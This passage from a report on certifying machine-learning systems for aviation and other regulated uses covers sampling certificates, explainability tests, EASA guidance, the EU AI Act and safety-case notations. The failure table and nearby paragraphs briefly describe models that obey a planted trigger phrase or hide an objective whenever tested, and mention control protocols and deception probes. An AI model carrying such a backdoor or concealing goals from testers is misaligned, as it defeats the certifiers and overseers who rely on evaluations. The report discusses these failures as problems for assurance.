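Levy and Perl defend the opposite approach. Their sampling tool, RoMA, works without access to the model's internals, and they leave explainability, fairness and behaviour outside the tested range to other rules. Their certificate does not contradict the separation theorem, because it applies only within the tested range. If that range covers only July, for example, the certificate does not apply to a cold morning. They would add a monitor that triggers a safe fallback when conditions leave the range.

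Some evidence supports the method. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the sampled estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But an error of up to 1% is not reassuring if the acceptable failure rate is much smaller than 1%.

Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with a car's emergency braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours, though they report no measurements. The formula that they recommend for planning the number of samples shows how hard this would be. It is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average from a sample is likely to be from the truth. To keep the error below a margin t, with a probability of at most α of being wrong, it requires

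n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²).

If the target were one failure in a billion images, t could be no larger than 0.000000001. At 99% confidence, n would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73 million years at a thousand images a second. The tool starts only from images the network already classifies correctly, so a reviewer would also need the network's ordinary error rate. Certification from outside looks much more practical for modest failure-rate targets than for the strictest ones in aviation.

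*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, treats explanation as one of three ways to hold an AI system to account. It favors a mathematical guarantee when people can state both the problem and the solution completely, as with encryption. Statistical evidence suits problems with measurable outcomes, if society can tolerate some bad outcomes while the evidence accumulates. Explanation is for the remaining cases, in which the goals are unclear or the inputs may be wrong. Always requiring explanations could also lead developers to reject a more accurate system because nobody can put its reasoning into familiar terms.

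Doshi-Velez and colleagues give, as one example of statistical evidence, an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. This record would be a strong reason to trust the system, even without an account of how it works. But an authority would not have the record when deciding whether to approve the first such system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out that a good overall record cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision.

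The explanation they have in mind usually doesn't require access to the model's internals either. Suppose an applicant suspects a bank's software of refusing a loan because of race. An investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed and see whether the decision changes. This is the same approach as switching on the lens heater. The test is harder with images, because an investigator who suspects a face-recognition system of treating women differently would need a second face that differs only in gender.

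### A readable last step

Landgrebe goes further and argues that nobody can explain a deep neural network. He defines an explanation as a causal account of how the model gets from input to output, and believes that millions or billions of interacting terms make one impossible. He thinks explainable AI offers only interpretations that give people a subjective sense of understanding. He wants engineers to specify what a system must do, build it from parts and test it against the specification. He uses aircraft as an example, saying that engineers cannot model exactly how lift works but can specify the conditions in which a plane may fly.

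Landgrebe's "certified AI" nevertheless includes a good deal of explanation. In one example, a customer writes to an electricity company's chatbot to revoke a contract. The first components turn the message into a logical formula. A theorem prover compares the formula with a list of known requests, and a set of rules then carries out the request or, if no formula fits, passes the message to a person. The last two steps follow rules that an engineer can read and test. Landgrebe says a final step of this kind is enough to make the whole system explainable.

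The design could suit a runway detector, with a final step that rejects any position that conflicts with the airport map. But the rules depend on a correct translation, a weakness Landgrebe acknowledges for the chatbot. If the network interprets "I don't want to cancel" as a cancellation, the rules will cancel the contract even though they are applied correctly. Similarly, the map check would catch a runway position in a lake, but perhaps not one three metres too far left.

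His claim that explanation is impossible also depends on his demanding definition of the term. The deception probes fall far short of a full causal account of a language model, but they give a reviewer information that the model's answers do not.

### A test for explainable models

If an authority requires a model that people can understand, it needs a way to check whether a model qualifies. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test to replace "we know it when we see it". They represent the model as a network of calculations and divide it into parts. Somebody writes a claim about what each part does and supplies evidence that the claim is true, then does the same for how the parts combine, until the claims cover the whole model. The intended audience must be able to understand the claims and accept the evidence.

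Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke over five years. The model has 12 predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and three interactions between them. The explanation has 12 claims about individual predictors, four about groups of them and one about the whole model. The claim about age, for instance, is that each extra year raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. They used AI tools to draft the explanation and then checked it by hand against the original publications.

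For small models, this test is a better answer to the separation theorem than the fidelity score. Anyone who applied it to the flawed runway detector would have to write down that the heater signal stops the detector from reporting a runway. Any pilot could see the problem from that description, without a trusted model for comparison.

Larger models are harder to explain. In a formula that adds up 10,000 inputs, each term is easy to explain, but the reader learns almost nothing about the whole from "they all add up". Merry and colleagues also consider a small neural network with 336 connections between fully connected layers. It has about 10¹⁰¹ possible groups of connections, and nothing in its layout suggests which ones do anything meaningful. A blind search is therefore hopeless, though a better method may exist. They present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails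 it might still be explainable by other means. A model can also pass the test and be wrong, because the evidence only has to show what the model does.

### Which failures need evidence from inside

Much depends on whether somebody can name the dangerous condition and create it before the system goes into use.

| Failure | What could reveal it | Is a look inside needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses too many runways in the tested conditions | Enough independent trials | No |
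| Fails when the lens heater is on | A test with the heater on, or a monitor in flight | No |
| Recognises horses by the notes on the photographs | A heat map to suggest the cause, then a test with the notes moved | Not strictly, but it helps |
| Obeys a planted phrase that nobody can guess | An audit of the model's structure, on inputs that reveal the phrase | Yes |
| Hides an objective whenever people test it | Possibly probes, though they cannot prove that no objective exists | Yes |

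Current methods are worst at providing the evidence that certifiers need for the last two failures. An authority that insisted on this evidence might approve nothing, or might accept a weak audit because no stronger one existed.

The authority could instead certify a larger system that remains safe even if the model fails. Seth and Sankarapu discuss such proposals for AI models, called control protocols, which aim to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it has a hidden objective. They think these protocols address a different question, because many laws concern the model itself. The difference may matter less for an airline. If an independent instrument checks the runway position and the crew can still land by hand, the authority may be able to accept a detector that nobody understands. It would then need good evidence that the instrument doesn't fail on the same mornings as the camera.

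## Do laws and standards demand explanations before approval?

Whether an authority may accept a detector that nobody understands also depends on the rules the authority works under. In Europe, most of the rules that would require a model explanation are still guidance, drafts or laws that don't apply yet. The rules developers already have to follow are mostly older than modern machine learning, and they require something closer to an evidence explanation.

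### What aircraft software already has to show

DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, gives no rationale for its 71 objectives as a set. But a developer must have adequate evidence for each objective, and merely filing a document isn't enough. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that a test report must support the objective for which it is cited, agree with the project's other records and pass review by someone who didn't produce it. Requirements for independent review increase with the danger of a failure.

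Suppose the runway company files its 3,000 July images as evidence that the detector works in all the weather listed in its requirements. A reviewer should reject them as inadequate. To defend any piece of evidence, the company must be able to explain why it supports the objective it was filed for. DO-178C therefore requires reasons for the individual steps.

DO-178C also requires traceability. For the most critical software, a developer must link every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a problem even if it works. An assessor can ask what any line of a conventional autopilot's code is for, and the developer must be able to answer. This is a rough form of model explanation, and aviation had it long before neural networks were considered for aircraft.

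Nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network back to a requirement. The company can require the detector to find runways in rain, but no requirement sets the value of any weight. Zietsman quotes a research report for EASA, the European aviation regulator, that calls the connection between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

Zietsman also blames randomness, since some AI models give different answers to the same question. That is a problem for chatbots, but a runway detector with fixed weights should normally mark the same image the same way every time. The detector would still fail the traceability requirement. ED-324, an industry standard that its drafters aimed to finish in December 2026, would have developers trace the origins of data and models instead of lines of code. An assessor could then find out where a weight came from, but not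 what it does.

Regulators who want explainable AI therefore seem to be asking partly for a replacement for something they used to get from the code itself.

### EASA's nineteen objectives

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets out nineteen objectives for explainability (EXP-01 to EXP-19), divided by audience. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to see in detail how the system works internally. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, who need explanations suited to the task they are doing.

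The development objectives run from EXP-01 to EXP-09. Under them, the applicant (the company that wants approval) should:

- list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, work out what they need and document the methods that will provide it (EXP-01 to EXP-03)
- design the system to indicate its confidence in each output, and to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits (EXP-04 to EXP-07)
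- record the results of this monitoring, along with enough other data to reconstruct what the system did before an accident (EXP-08 and EXP-09).

Most of what EASA's nine objectives call for is not explanation in the ordinary sense. The monitors and recorders would be just as useful if nobody knew why the network marks runways where it does. EXP-05, for example, calls for a check that inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the applicant guarantees the system's performance. Such a monitor would detect the lens heater coming on for the first time if the heater signal were among the monitored inputs. The number of objectives may therefore lead readers to think EASA demands more insight into the model than it does.

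EXP-02 is more ambitious, since the explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect leftover bias and support the absence of unintended behaviour. Nobody can currently prove from a network's internals that it has no unintended behaviour, so an authority would have to decide how much support is enough. EXP-03 leaves the choice of methods to the applicant. EASA mentions heat maps and pictures of what individual parts of a network respond to, but calls the list illustrative and expects it to change with research.

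EASA also considers explainability "impractical" without the confidence provided by "learning assurance". Learning assurance is the planned work a company does to show that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the model performs well enough and generalizes to new data. It covers the choice of data, the training and the tests.

That is too strong if taken literally. The image classifier that recognised horses by the notes on the photographs would have failed any decent learning assurance, and its heat maps were useful because it was a bad model. EASA expects explainability methods to help with learning assurance, so each supports the other. The sentence makes more sense as a warning to applicants that heat maps can't replace good data and thorough tests.

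### Explanations for the crew

The amount of operational explanation EASA expects depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, the system improves what the user already sees, for instance by marking other aircraft on a display, and EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient. From Level 1B, where a system might recommend an airport for a diversion, the user needs explanations to decide whether to follow the advice. At Level 3B, the system acts without supervision and has no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during the operation.

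EASA pays considerable attention to when explanations are given. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. Training can also provide part of the explanation in advance, since pilots who have learned how a system works can often interpret its actions themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability. The applicant should also match the level of detail to the situation and the user's expertise.

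Under EXP-12, the user should be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision was appropriate. EASA suggests including the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor and the source of the data. The user can only judge the decision this way if the explanation is faithful. A pilot who reads that the system chose an airport for its weather will check the weather, and will miss the problem if the system chose it for the price of fuel.

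EXP-17 is meant to address this. It requires only that the applicant "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each relevant output. EASA suggests at some length how applicants could make explanations clear, relevant and timely, but for validity it gives no way to show compliance and no test for a reviewer to apply. An applicant could borrow a test from researchers, such as scrambling the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes, but the concept paper doesn't require this.

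### How binding the guidance is

EASA describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can apply the material to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and the applicant will handle a particular issue. For the first companies to seek approval, the guidance may therefore be closer to a rule than it looks.

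The paper also limits which systems EASA initially planned to accept. Systems trained on labelled examples would be accepted only if their machine-learning parts were below the two strictest assurance levels, A and B. Systems trained without labels would be accepted only at level D, which is for minor failures. These limits would have excluded the American runway alignment system, which is at level A. EASA set them because it had little operating experience and some of the means of showing compliance did not exist yet. They matter more than any of the nineteen objectives because a company could not get around them by writing a better explanation.

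### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA started to turn this guidance into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Levels 1 and 2 in the concept paper).

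The proposed framework still includes explainability, which Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists among its key elements, alongside technical robustness and human oversight. Some of the surrounding material has moved. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from around the time of the proposal, shows how EASA sorted its ethics objectives against the articles of the AI Act. A question about how people interact with the system moved to explainability, and overreliance moved to human factors. Moving overreliance probably makes sense, since a pilot can rely too much on a system however well its outputs are explained.

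The proposal is not yet law. Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not issued its responses by September. A second proposal will then apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, such as aircraft design. Until then, an aircraft manufacturer can't look up exactly which explanations it will have to supply.

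On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, where the human user may be somewhere else or absent. EASA still lists it as a proposed issue on its website.

Level 3 changes who needs explanations. Issue 02 already anticipated that development explainability would be necessary at every level, while operational explainability is no longer needed once nobody is operating the system. For a fully autonomous cargo drone, the certifier and the accident investigator would be among the few people with a reason to read an explanation. The certifier would have to judge it without feedback from crews who use the drone every day.

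EASA may also be broadening its definition of explainability. Its 2024 definition concerns how an AI application produces its results. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". A note that all the test flights took place in July would fit this description, though it contains no information about the network. EASA also suggests that authorities ask for evidence explanations, namely how the evidence connects to the safety assessment and which parts they can review themselves. But the paper is a summary for discussion and its wording has no legal force, so it is only limited evidence of a change.

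### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post by a European research project on trustworthy AI. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

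The Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, and its Article 108 requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so EASA needed its own proposal. The duties described below, from the Act as adopted in 2024, apply directly to systems such as recruitment software and face recognition.

Article 11 is the main provision for assessors. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up technical documentation that lets authorities and independent assessors judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also say why its performance metrics are appropriate.

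That last item is an evidence explanation, though a small one. For a runway detector, it would cover why the company counted missed images rather than failed approaches. If recruitment software were much less accurate for some groups of applicants, its provider would have to explain why overall accuracy is a good measure. But Annex IV doesn't require an argument connecting the tests to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. A provider can supply every item on the list and leave the assessor to work out how they support that conclusion.

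Often no outside assessor will read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Article 43 lets most providers check their own systems, so the first independent reader may be an authority investigating a complaint. Where a notified body (an independent assessor that a member state has designated) does examine the system, it gets access to the training and test data. It can see the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient. To find the flaws that the separation theorem describes, the assessor would need that access from the start, and might not know that the other checks had been insufficient.

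Articles 13 and 14 are about deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a system. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose model has no such capacity may therefore have little to report on that point, but it must still meet the general transparency duty. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

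Article 86 adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions. For example, a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system can ask the company for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant gets this explanation after the decision, long after the software was approved.

The emphasis on deployers and affected people fits the EU's stated reasons for the law. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in an application for benefits. That is a good reason to give an applicant an explanation, but a weaker reason to give one to a certifier, who could look for the same unfairness in the results for thousands of applicants.

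### Voluntary standards and hospital software

Technical specifications give developers more detail. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, describes methods for explaining machine-learning models and AI systems, and gives guidance on which ones suit different people's aims over a system's life. An applicant could choose from these methods to answer EASA's EXP-03. ETSI TS 104 224, from the European telecommunications standards body, covers explicability, which roughly means that developers can show their working. It separates what they can document in advance, such as the system's purpose and data sources, from the records the system keeps as it runs. Both specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

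In England, by contrast, the law requires an explanation of the safety evidence for health software. Two NHS standards, both mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, each require a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, has to approve the report. The person judging the safety argument may therefore be a doctor or nurse with no experience developing AI.

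This is still not certification in the strict sense, because the manufacturer and the hospital each employ their own safety officer. But the hospital has its own patients to consider, and its officer can question the manufacturer's report before the software reaches a ward.

The NHS standards were also designed for conventional software, and they don't specify how a manufacturer should document a model's reasoning. The Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework is a proposal to fill this gap by having clinical safety officers use model explanations as evidence in the existing hazard logs and safety cases. The route to compliance would not change. One method of producing such explanations, SHAP, assigns each input feature a numerical share of a model's prediction. If SHAP assigned a large share of a sepsis detection model's prediction to the hour when a nurse took the blood sample, the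 officer could log this as a hazard and ask for a separate test on patients admitted at night.

SHAP, like the horse classifier's heat maps, would be more useful here for suggesting tests than for closing a hazard. The proposal has no legal force, so a manufacturer can currently satisfy the NHS standards without any model explanation if its safety case is good enough.

The table compares the texts that are already final. It leaves out EASA's drafts, whose wording may still change.

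| Text | What someone has to explain | Audience | Binding? | Test of faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Why each piece of evidence supports its objective, and what each piece of code is for | Independent reviewers and the authority | In practice, as the usual route to approval | None for model explanations, though reviewers check the evidence |
| EASA Issue 02, EXP-01 to EXP-09 | How the model works and what it did in operation | Engineers, authorities, investigators | Only if EASA applies it to a project | No |
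| EASA Issue 02, EXP-10 to EXP-19 | Why the system produced an output | Pilots, controllers, maintenance staff | Only if EASA applies it to a project | EXP-17 requires validity but sets no test |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | The system's logic, design choices and choice of metrics | Authorities and notified bodies | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits | Deployers and their staff | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
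| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | How models and systems reach their outputs | Anyone with a stake in the system | No | Guidance on methods, with no pass mark |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | The system's purpose, data and decisions | People who examine the system | No | No |
| NHS DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Why the system is safe enough for clinical use | Clinical safety officers and health organisations | Yes, in England | None for model explanations |

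EASA could add a test of faithfulness without waiting for new legislation, by writing the test into a Certification Review Item for a single aircraft.

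## How does a written argument connect results to a safety claim?

In a safety case, the developer has to write down how the evidence supports the conclusion, a job that the AI Act's documentation rules leave to the assessor. A fluent summary is not enough, because it can leave out most of the reasoning without anyone noticing. Suppose the company with the runway detector submits this:

> The company tested the detector on 3,000 images from real approaches in varied summer conditions, and it found the runway in every image. With 95% confidence, it misses the runway in fewer than 0.1% of images. Pilots can therefore rely on it for daylight approaches.

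The company gives no reason to think that the test approaches resemble future ones, or that 3,000 images amount to 3,000 separate trials. The phrase "a variety of summer conditions" is too vague to be proved wrong. Even so, a pilot would probably find nothing to object to.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector will find the runway on next summer's approaches". Test results become evidence only when somebody connects them to a claim. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) recommends doing this in two steps. The first step connects the results to a claim about something measured, for example that the detector found the runway in all 3,000 images. The second connects that claim to one about something useful, such as how the detector will perform next summer. The warrant is the stated reason for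 moving from the first claim to the second.

They give a wartime example in which the conclusion depended on the warrant. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. The damaged planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage and only 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour most. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the counts left out planes with heavy engine damage because those planes were not coming back, and he recommended armour for the places without holes. The counts were correct, but the case for armouring the fuselage relied on the mistaken, unstated assumption that damage to surviving planes shows where planes are most vulnerable.

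An argument also needs a context, meaning the conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold. And it needs defeaters, the specific doubts that would break a step if they turned out to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, which for the runway detector might be:

- a rebutting defeater, which attacks the claim itself: a recording from August in which the detector misses a runway
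- an undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence: the company tested an older version of the software
- an undercutting defeater, which attacks the link between them: all the test flights took place in calm air.

### The runway case with its reasons

The company could use these parts to write its case again (the details are invented):

- Claim: on no more than 9.5% of approaches will the detector miss the runway in any of 100 sampled images, with 95% confidence.
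- Context: daylight approaches to dry runways at 12 named airports, from June to August, with version 4 of the software.
- Evidence: 30 test flights in July, with 100 images from each and no misses.
- Why the flights represent real approaches: they covered all 12 airports at times from sunrise to sunset, and the pilots followed the airline's usual approach paths. A common kind of summer approach that no test flight included would refute this.
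- Why the flights count as independent: each took place on a different day, and the company chose the order of the airports at random. It counts flights, not images. An influence common to all the flights, such as an unusually clear month, would refute this.
- Why a miss is a fair measure of failure: the company counted any mark more than two metres from the true runway edge as a miss, and the landing system can correct smaller errors. A stage of the landing at which a smaller error is dangerous would refute this.

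The claim is now much weaker because the company could find no honest reason to treat the images as independent and had to base the claim on 30 flights instead. An authority would probably reject the case for having too few flights, and it should have rejected the first version for the same reason. It would probably ask for more flights, and 300 without a miss would lower the limit to about 1%.

People who know nothing about neural networks can now check individual steps. An airport manager might notice that two of the 12 airports are about to resurface their runways, so those runways will look different next summer. A pilot might ask how many of the flights landed in a strong crosswind, because an aircraft in a crosswind flies with its nose turned into the wind and the runway appears off-centre to the camera. If none did, the flights do not represent real approaches, and the company has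 to fly more of them or exclude crosswinds from the context. An engineer who knows the landing system can say whether two metres is still tolerable just before touchdown.

The same pilot might have thought of crosswinds while reading the first version, but could not have said whether anything was wrong, because "a variety of summer conditions" may or may not have included them.

### What the diagrams add

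The company could write the same reasons as prose, and many pilots would probably prefer that. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues warn in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that readers often struggle to pick out the separate claims, and the inferences between them, in an argument written only as narrative text. Engineers therefore tend to draw their arguments as diagrams, usually in one of two notations.

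Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the company Adelard developed, has a node for each claim and each piece of evidence, and argument nodes that hold the reasons. In the form that Bloomfield and Rushby use, one claim can link to another only through an argument node. An engineer who wants to get from "no misses on 30 flights" to "pilots can rely on the detector" has to put something in that node or leave it visibly empty, whereas in prose the word "therefore" can hide the missing reason.

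In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which comes from the University of York, claims are called goals and evidence is called solutions. Other boxes show the strategy for dividing a goal into smaller ones, the context, and the assumptions. In a simple example from Hawkins and colleagues, the top goal is that a system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy is to argue safety hazard by hazard, with one goal for each. A context box refers to the hazard list, and an assumption box states that the list is complete and correct. GSN also has a symbol for a goal that nobody has supported yet, whereas a prose report shows no gap when the writer forgets to discuss a hazard.

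The CAE and GSN notations differ mostly in the shapes of their boxes and the direction of their arrows, according to Rushby. But CAE users put more effort into the written justification of each step, while GSN users try to convey the argument through its structure. CAE would probably be better for the runway detector, because the doubtful parts of its argument are the reasons. GSN might be more useful for a complete landing system with dozens of hazards.

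Neither notation fixes a bad argument. Rushby also complains that parts of both have no exact meaning, and that two teams may read the same claim differently. If the test team takes "dry runway" to mean one without puddles and the airline takes it to mean one without any moisture, the argument will be wrong even though the diagram looks fine.

### Stricter rules for each step

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make such arguments more rigorous. It builds on CAE but allows only five kinds of step. Four connect claims to other claims. A writer can use them to split a claim into parts, make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with one about a related property or model, or calculate one quantity from others. The fifth connects a claim to evidence. Reviewers judge this last kind differently because they can use logic to check that one claim follows from others, but not that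 a measurement supports a claim.

In a logical step, the smaller claims should imply the larger one. Suppose the company argues that its landing system is safe because it handles a missed runway, a wrong runway and a late detection. That follows only if there are no other hazards, so the company has to add and support a side-claim that the list is complete. Without it, the three smaller claims only suggest that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby discourage steps that only suggest their conclusion, because each contains a doubt that nobody has identified.

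For a step that rests on evidence, reviewers should consider how much the evidence changed their minds. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure, before any tests, that the detector can cope with crosswinds. A detector that copes will pass the test flights. If the flights took place in calm air, a detector that cannot cope would usually pass too, say 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's confidence after a pass should be

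0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

If the flights took place in strong crosswinds and a bad detector would pass only 10% of the time, it should be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.98.

Almost all of the reviewer's 82% confidence was there before the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures that separate this prior confidence from what the tests added. One is the logarithm of a ratio, which divides the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is about 1.1 for the calm flights and 10 for the windy ones. They also advise looking for a second piece of evidence that differs from the first, since another month of calm flights would add little. Reviewers don't have to assign numbers, as long as they think in these terms.

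The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", which means that the developers have left no credible doubt that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby's software, Clarissa, enforces a version of this rule. It marks any claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top. One unanswered question about crosswinds would therefore leave the company without a valid case. The company could refute the defeater with flight records, change the argument or change the detector.

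Some doubts cannot be eliminated. For example, a flock of birds could block the camera just before landing. The company may keep this as a residual doubt if the risk (likelihood multiplied by harm) is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into three levels. Significant risks have to be fixed. Minor risks can stay if there are few of them, so ten might be acceptable but not a hundred. Negligible risks can stay even in large numbers.

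This is the least rigorous part of the method, because experts still have to estimate the risks and set the threshold by judgement, and for some doubts nobody can work out the harm. A company in a hurry could label crosswinds "minor", but it would at least have to do so in writing, where an assessor could object.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessor to end each review with a "sentencing statement" explaining why the system is or isn't safe enough, how the assessor explored the doubts, and what evidence could disprove the judgement. This would give the authority a narrative explanation from someone other than the company.

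They are less hopeful about machine learning. A safety case can only set out reasons that already exist in a system's design, and they suspect that machine-learning systems may lack the structure to provide such reasons. The argument would then have to depend mostly on the other parts of the landing system, such as the backup instrument and the crew.

### Safety and confidence as separate arguments

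Hawkins and colleagues object to putting everything in one argument. They say writers tend to include anything that might bear on safety, so the argument gets long and rambling and reviewers lose track of how the evidence relates to the risks. They propose writing a safety argument that contains only claims about the system and how it controls each hazard, and a separate confidence argument that gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

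Marks on the GSN diagram, called assurance claim points, connect the two. Each mark sits on a link the reader would otherwise have to take on trust: that the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one, that the context is right, or that the evidence is good enough. For each mark, the developer justifies the link, lists the gaps in knowledge about it, and explains why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

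Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers risks such as low blood sugar, electric shock and infection, and refers to the pump's design document. In the confidence argument, the developer considers whether that document describes the pump patients actually have. The word processor could have corrupted the file, but tests of the real pump would show that. A patient could have altered the pump, but its internal checks would probably detect this.

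Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument could hide relevant reasoning from domain experts. In the runway case, the reasons for treating the July flights as representative and independent would go into the confidence argument, so a pilot who read only the safety argument would be little better off than with the fluent paragraph. Assurance 2.0 keeps side-claims next to the claims they support, which seems safer for such readers. But Bloomfield and Rushby also want to keep arguments short, so they move specialist material, such as the theory behind a testing method, into separate documents for specialists to review. Hawkins and colleagues report that separation made their arguments clearer and the core safety argument shorter, based on preliminary experience rather than a comparison of how well reviewers did.

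### Can anyone calculate confidence in an argument?

Once the reasons are explicit, it is tempting to give each one a probability and calculate the overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to do this. Suppose a claim depends on four statements and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the statements are independent, the reviewer can multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81.

The "sum of doubts" method doesn't assume independence. It adds up the four doubts and gives a lower limit:

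1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80.

The methods agree closely here, but both give very low results for large arguments. With 256 statements at 99% each, multiplying gives about 8% and adding up the doubts gives zero. Adding another relevant claim to a case always lowers its score unless the company is completely certain of the claim, so a thorough case can look worse than a careless one.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined, for NASA, twelve of the many other methods engineers have proposed. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probabilities of connected statements affect each other. Most of the rest kept disbelief separate from uncertainty. Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results still made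 sense. They kept the original weights wherever possible, so that nobody could blame the results on unusual weights.

Nine of the twelve methods produced implausible results, and the other three had no example suitable for the test. In one case, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them was almost worthless. The weak evidence lowered the score for the whole system only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

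Another method would produce 86% confidence that the system was safe even if the analyst had only 0.1% confidence that the hazard list was complete. A third would assign very high confidence to a hazard list written by two incompetent engineers, because its checklist covers whether information about their competence is available, even if that information is unfavorable.

The inventors had done little to rule out such problems. They had empirically assessed only two of the twelve methods, one in an experiment with 31 students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether a critical system may operate.

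Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older methods use one number both to judge whether the reasoning is sound and to measure how confident people should be. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as sound. This resolves the 86% example, because reviewers who distrusted the hazard list so completely would reject the argument before calculating confidence. Multiplication also prevents good evidence from hiding bad evidence, because if one hazard is at 5%, the overall result can be no higher than 5%.

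This is a good reply to some of the counterexamples, but Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on the counterexamples, and the relabelling problem seems likely to remain. If a reviewer gives one hazard 80% and then splits it into 19 hazards at 80% each, multiplication lowers the result from 80% to about 1%. The reviewer could raise the 19 numbers to allow for the evidence they share, but would have to judge how far to raise them.

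Bloomfield and Rushby don't ask much of the numbers anyway. They use them to find weak parts of an argument and compare different versions of it, and they leave the final decision to people. They also show why even moderate confidence can be valuable. Let c be the confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and p the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability that it survives n flights is

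c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n.

This never falls below c, however large n gets. If c is 90%, the system has at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, which no realistic number of test flights could show. The result is more useful for conventional software, which might have no dangerous faults, than for a neural network that will inevitably get some images wrong.

### A frontier AI safety case

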